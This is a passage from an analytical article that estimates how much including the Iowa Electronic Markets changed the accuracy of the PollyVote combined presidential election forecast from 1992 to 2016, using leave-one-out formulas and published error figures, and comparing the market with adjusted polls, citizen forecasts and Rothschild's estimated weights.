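forecast without the market = (kP − M) / (k − 1).

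On September 7, 2016, for example, the six components, including the market at 52.7%, averaged 52.25% for Clinton. Without the market, the average would have been (6 × 52.25 − 52.7) / 5 = 52.16%. Clinton got 51.1%, so including the market made that day's forecast worse, though by less than 0.1 points.

The same formula works for errors, with a plus sign for forecasts that are too high and a minus sign for those that are too low. It shows that a market can improve the average even when it is much less accurate than the other methods. If the market errs in the same direction as the average of the other components, including it helps only when its error is smaller than theirs. If it errs in the opposite direction, including it helps as long as its error is less than 2k − 1 times theirs, which is seven times with four components and eleven times with six.

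Nobody seems to have published a comparison of PollyVote's accuracy with and without the Iowa market, but the published errors can be used to estimate the gain for 2016 and set some limits on it for the six elections before that.

### The 2016 estimate

Over the last 100 days of the 2016 campaign, the PollyVote's average error was 1.9 points and the market's was 4.8. With six components, the error without the market comes to (6 × 1.9 − 4.8) / 5, or about 1.3 points. This estimate uses two published averages and assumes that both forecasts were too high for Clinton every day. The chapter by Graefe and colleagues supports that assumption, because it gives the same two figures for the average error with direction taken into account, and they would be smaller if the errors had sometimes gone the other way.

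The chapter's signed errors for the other five components average 1.2 points, close to the estimate. The true error without the market could be higher if the forecast without it was sometimes too low for Clinton, but it cannot be above 1.8 points, the typical error of those five components. Including the market therefore made the 2016 forecast worse, most likely by about 0.6 points.

### Combinations of two, three and four components

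The closest published evidence for other years comes from Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues, who analyzed the 2004, 2008 and 2012 elections. They averaged every possible set of components and compared each average's error with the typical error of its components. They also counted the days on which the forecasts in each set fell on both sides of the result.

| Components averaged | Days with bracketing | Error reduction |
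|---|---|---|
| All four | 72% | 48% |
| Without the market | 50% | 32% |
| Without experts | 67% | 31% |
| Without models | 59% | 35% |
| Without polls | 68% | 48% |

The 32% and 48% reductions have different baselines, because adding the market also changes the components' typical error. The 16-point difference between them therefore does not measure the market's contribution. Suppose three components have errors of +2, +2 and −1 points. Their typical error is 1.67 and their average is off by 1.0, a reduction of 40%. Adding a fourth component with no error lowers the typical error to 1.25 and the combined error to 0.75. The reduction is still 40%, although the combined forecast's error has fallen by a quarter. For the same reason, the two 48% figures do not mean that the polls added nothing.

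The bracketing figures don't have this problem. The four components together bracketed the result on 72% of days, but without the market they did so on only 50%. So the market must have been alone on its side of the result on 22% of days. By the same calculation, the models were alone on 13% of days, the experts on 5% and the polls on 4%.

On the days when the market was alone on its side of the actual result, including it almost certainly helped, because it would have done harm only if its error was more than seven times the others' average error. On the 28% of days when all four components were on the same side, the market helped only if it was closer to the result than the average of the others. These percentages come from only three campaigns, so a long disagreement in one of them could account for much of the 22%.

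### Limits for the elections from 1992 to 2012

The study's error comparisons support a stronger conclusion, that including the market made the PollyVote more accurate whenever the market beat it. On any day, k times the PollyVote's error equals the market's error plus (k − 1) times the error without the market. So if the market's average error was smaller than the PollyVote's, the average error without the market must have been larger than the PollyVote's.

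In 2008, the PollyVote had 30% more error than the market. If the PollyVote's error is set at 1, the market's was 0.77. Without the market, the PollyVote's error would have been at least (4 − 0.77) / 3 = 1.08 and at most 1.24, the typical error of the other three components. Including the market therefore cut the error by 7% to 19%.

The table applies this method to every election. The ranges are calculated from rounded figures and do not appear in the papers.

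| Election | Market's error (PollyVote = 1) | PollyVote's error with the market, compared with leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 1.37 | between 22% lower and 23% higher |
| 1996 | 0.76 | 11% to 21% lower |
| 2000 | 0.84 | 7% to 47% lower |
| 2004 | 1.32 | between 44% lower and 12% higher |
| 2008 | 0.77 | 7% to 19% lower |
| 2012 | 3.85 | 38% to 62% lower |
| 2016 | 2.53 | 7% to 44% higher |

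Finding the 2012 range takes one more step, because the market's error that year was too large for the method to give a useful limit. The 32% reduction for the three components without the market is an average over three elections, so the three percentages add up to 96. The reduction must have been at least 57% in 2004 and cannot have been negative in 2008, which leaves at most 39% for 2012. At 39%, the forecast without the market had about 1.6 times the PollyVote's error. The market was the least accurate component in the last 100 days of the 2012 campaign, but it apparently erred in the opposite direction from the others.

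Including the market thus helped in at least four of the seven elections and hurt in one. It is unknown whether it helped or hurt in 1992 and 2004. The four include the three elections in which the PollyVote was less accurate than the market.

Across the elections from 1992 to 2012, including the market reduced error by a mean of at least about 5%. With 2016 added, the possible results range from a mean increase in error of about 2% to a mean reduction of about 30%. A gain is much more likely than a loss, but its size cannot be determined from the published figures.

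### Whether the market repeats the polls

A market forecast that only matched the polls would add little to an average that already includes them. Whether the market is more accurate than the polls depends on how one interprets a poll.

*Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, by Berg, Nelson and Rietz, found that the Iowa market was closer than the polls to the election outcome 74% of the time. The researchers compared each poll with the market price on the poll's last day of interviews, before traders could have seen its results. The market's average error was 1.82 points, compared with 3.37 for the polls. The result hardly changed when they averaged the five latest polls or used only polls of likely voters.

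They chose unadjusted polls because they wanted results that would apply where there is no long polling history, because they saw no agreement on the best adjustment, and because the media report unadjusted polls.

Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, accepted these results but objected to the use of unadjusted polls. For each of the last 200 days of a campaign, they estimated from earlier elections how a poll on that day translates into a final vote:

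projected vote − 50 = α + β × (poll share − 50).

The constant α corrects for early polls' tendency to understate the incumbent party's support. The slope β rises from less than 0.4 at 200 days before the election to about 0.8 at the end. With a slope of 0.4 and no constant, a candidate with 60% in the polls is projected to get 54% of the vote.

From 1988 to 2004, this adjustment reduced the average error of the latest polls from 4.46 points to 2.13, compared with 2.41 for the market. Averaging the projections over a week lowered their error to 1.7 points and made them more accurate than the market on 63% of days. Smoothing the market prices in the same way made almost no difference.

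Both papers are right, because they compared the market with different things. The market was more accurate than unadjusted polls, but over the last 200 days before the election it was not more accurate than polls adjusted for how polls had behaved in the past. The second comparison is the relevant one for the PollyVote study of 1992 to 2012, because the study's poll component used a similar adjustment. In 2016 the PollyVote used averages from poll aggregators, so the comparison with unadjusted polls is more relevant to that year.

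In Erikson and Wlezien's results, the polls' advantage comes mostly from the early months of the campaign. The market was closer than the daily projections on 64% of days in the last month, 49% in the month before and 44% in the one before that. It was also closer on 64% of days between 91 and 120 days before the election, but in earlier periods on only 17% to 32% of days.

The PollyVote studies cover only the last 100 days before each election, when the market and poll projections were roughly equal in accuracy. The errors that Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues report imply that the market beat their poll projections in four of six elections, all but 1992 and 2012.

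The market's value to an average depends more on whether it differs from the polls in the direction of the result. If the result falls on the market's side of the poll forecast, moving that forecast slightly toward the market's makes it more accurate, even if the market overshoots. Erikson and Wlezien found that the market was on the right side of the latest poll projection 58% of the time. But much of this advantage came from ignoring odd polls, which a weekly average also does. Compared with weekly projections, the market was on the right side only 52% of the time.

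This again covers 200 days, and the results varied greatly by election. Compared with the daily projections, the market pointed in the right direction on 33% of days in 1988 and 41% in 1992, but on 77% in 1996 and 79% in 2000. In 1992 its prices kept implying a recovery by George H. W. Bush that never came. Erikson and Wlezien suggest that traders may have trusted an economic model by Ray Fair, which had a good record and predicted 56% for Bush. If so, market prices that year reflected the kind of forecast that the PollyVote's model component already included.

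The results for pairs of components give some support to the idea that the market overlaps with the polls. In the 2004 to 2012 data, averaging the market with the experts reduced the typical error by 29%, with the models by 28%, and with the polls by only 20%. Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues connect the smaller gain with a later finding by Erikson and Wlezien that market prices mostly follow the polls.

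The market and the polls fell on opposite sides of the result on 41% of days, almost as often as the market and the experts (43%). Polls and models did so on only 33%. The market probably took much of its information from the polls, but its errors were different enough from theirs for averaging to help.

### Citizen forecasts, a component with a proper test

The team did run a leave-one-out comparison for citizen forecasts. In *Accuracy gains of adding vote expectation surveys to a combined forecast*, Graefe (2015) calculated the PollyVote with and without them for the last 90 days before each of the six elections from 1992 to 2012. Adding them lowered the mean absolute error from 1.16 to 1.08 points, or 7%, but did not improve the earliest forecasts in the 90-day period.

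Citizen forecasts alone had an error of 1.32 points, larger than that of the average they improved. The formula gives a rough check on whether the gain continued in 2016. The citizen forecasts' error that year was 1.1 points, so the PollyVote's error without them would have been about (6 × 1.9 − 1.1) / 5 = 2.1 points instead of 1.9. By this estimate, including them reduced the error by about 8%, close to the gain in the earlier elections.

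Graefe used daily forecasts from public datasets, so anyone could run the same test for the market. That test would replace the wide ranges for 1992 and 2004 with exact figures.

### The 2020 regrouping

The 2020 formula's "expectations" component combines three methods that may share information. Graefe noted in 2024 that experts and crowd forecasters, including market traders, probably rely heavily on polls, while citizens may be influenced more by people they know. In 2016 all three methods overestimated Clinton.

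The earlier data give less support to this grouping. From 2004 to 2012, averaging the market with the experts improved accuracy more than averaging any other pair of methods did. At least in those elections, the two made quite different errors even though both measured expectations.

Graefe (2023) tested the revised formula on the five elections from 2004 to 2020 and found 8% less error than with the original. He concluded that forecasters choosing components should care more about diversity than about past accuracy. The test does not isolate the market's effect, because the revision also changed the weights of the other methods and added naive forecasts.

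By a rough calculation, the market's failure in 2016 could account for most of the gain. The revised formula's average error was 0.8 points, so an 8% reduction is about 0.07 points. If the only change had been to cut the market's weight in 2016 from 1/6 to 1/12 and share the difference among the other five components, that year's error would have fallen by about 0.3 points, or 0.06 when averaged over five elections.

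A smaller weight equally limits the damage from a bad market forecast and the benefit from a good one. A market error of 4.8 points moves the combined forecast by 0.8 points at a weight of 1/6, but by only 0.2 points at 1/24, the weight of the Iowa price in 2024. If the other components all miss in the same direction, as they sometimes did before 2016, a market with a weight of 1/24 can correct very little of the error.

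### Weights estimated from other markets

*Combining forecasts for elections* (Rothschild, 2015) provides an independent check by estimating weights from data instead of setting them equal. It combines polls, markets and "fundamentals", such as economic conditions and incumbency, for 202 state-level presidential and Senate races from 2004 to 2010. That is far more results to learn from than the PollyVote has, although races in the same year are not independent. The market prices came from winner-take-all contracts on Intrade, a larger commercial exchange, not the IEM.

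Rothschild corrected the prices for a bias in betting markets, which tend to price favorites too low and longshots too high. His correction turns a price of 80 cents into a 92% chance of winning. To forecast the probability of winning, he gave fundamentals, polls and markets equal weight 130 days before the election. The weight of fundamentals fell steadily to zero by Election Day, when polls and markets each had half. The markets therefore added information missing from the polls, even at the end of the campaign.

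The estimates for vote shares were very different, with the markets' weight falling from roughly a quarter 130 days before the election to close to zero on Election Day, when polls had more than 80%. Rothschild's explanation is that a winner-take-all price cannot distinguish a safe narrow win from a landslide, since the winner's contract trades near $1 in both cases. Iowa's vote-share contracts do make that distinction, so the near-zero weight is weak evidence of how much they should count. Rothschild's results do suggest that the best weights change during a campaign, whereas the PollyVote's weights are fixed.
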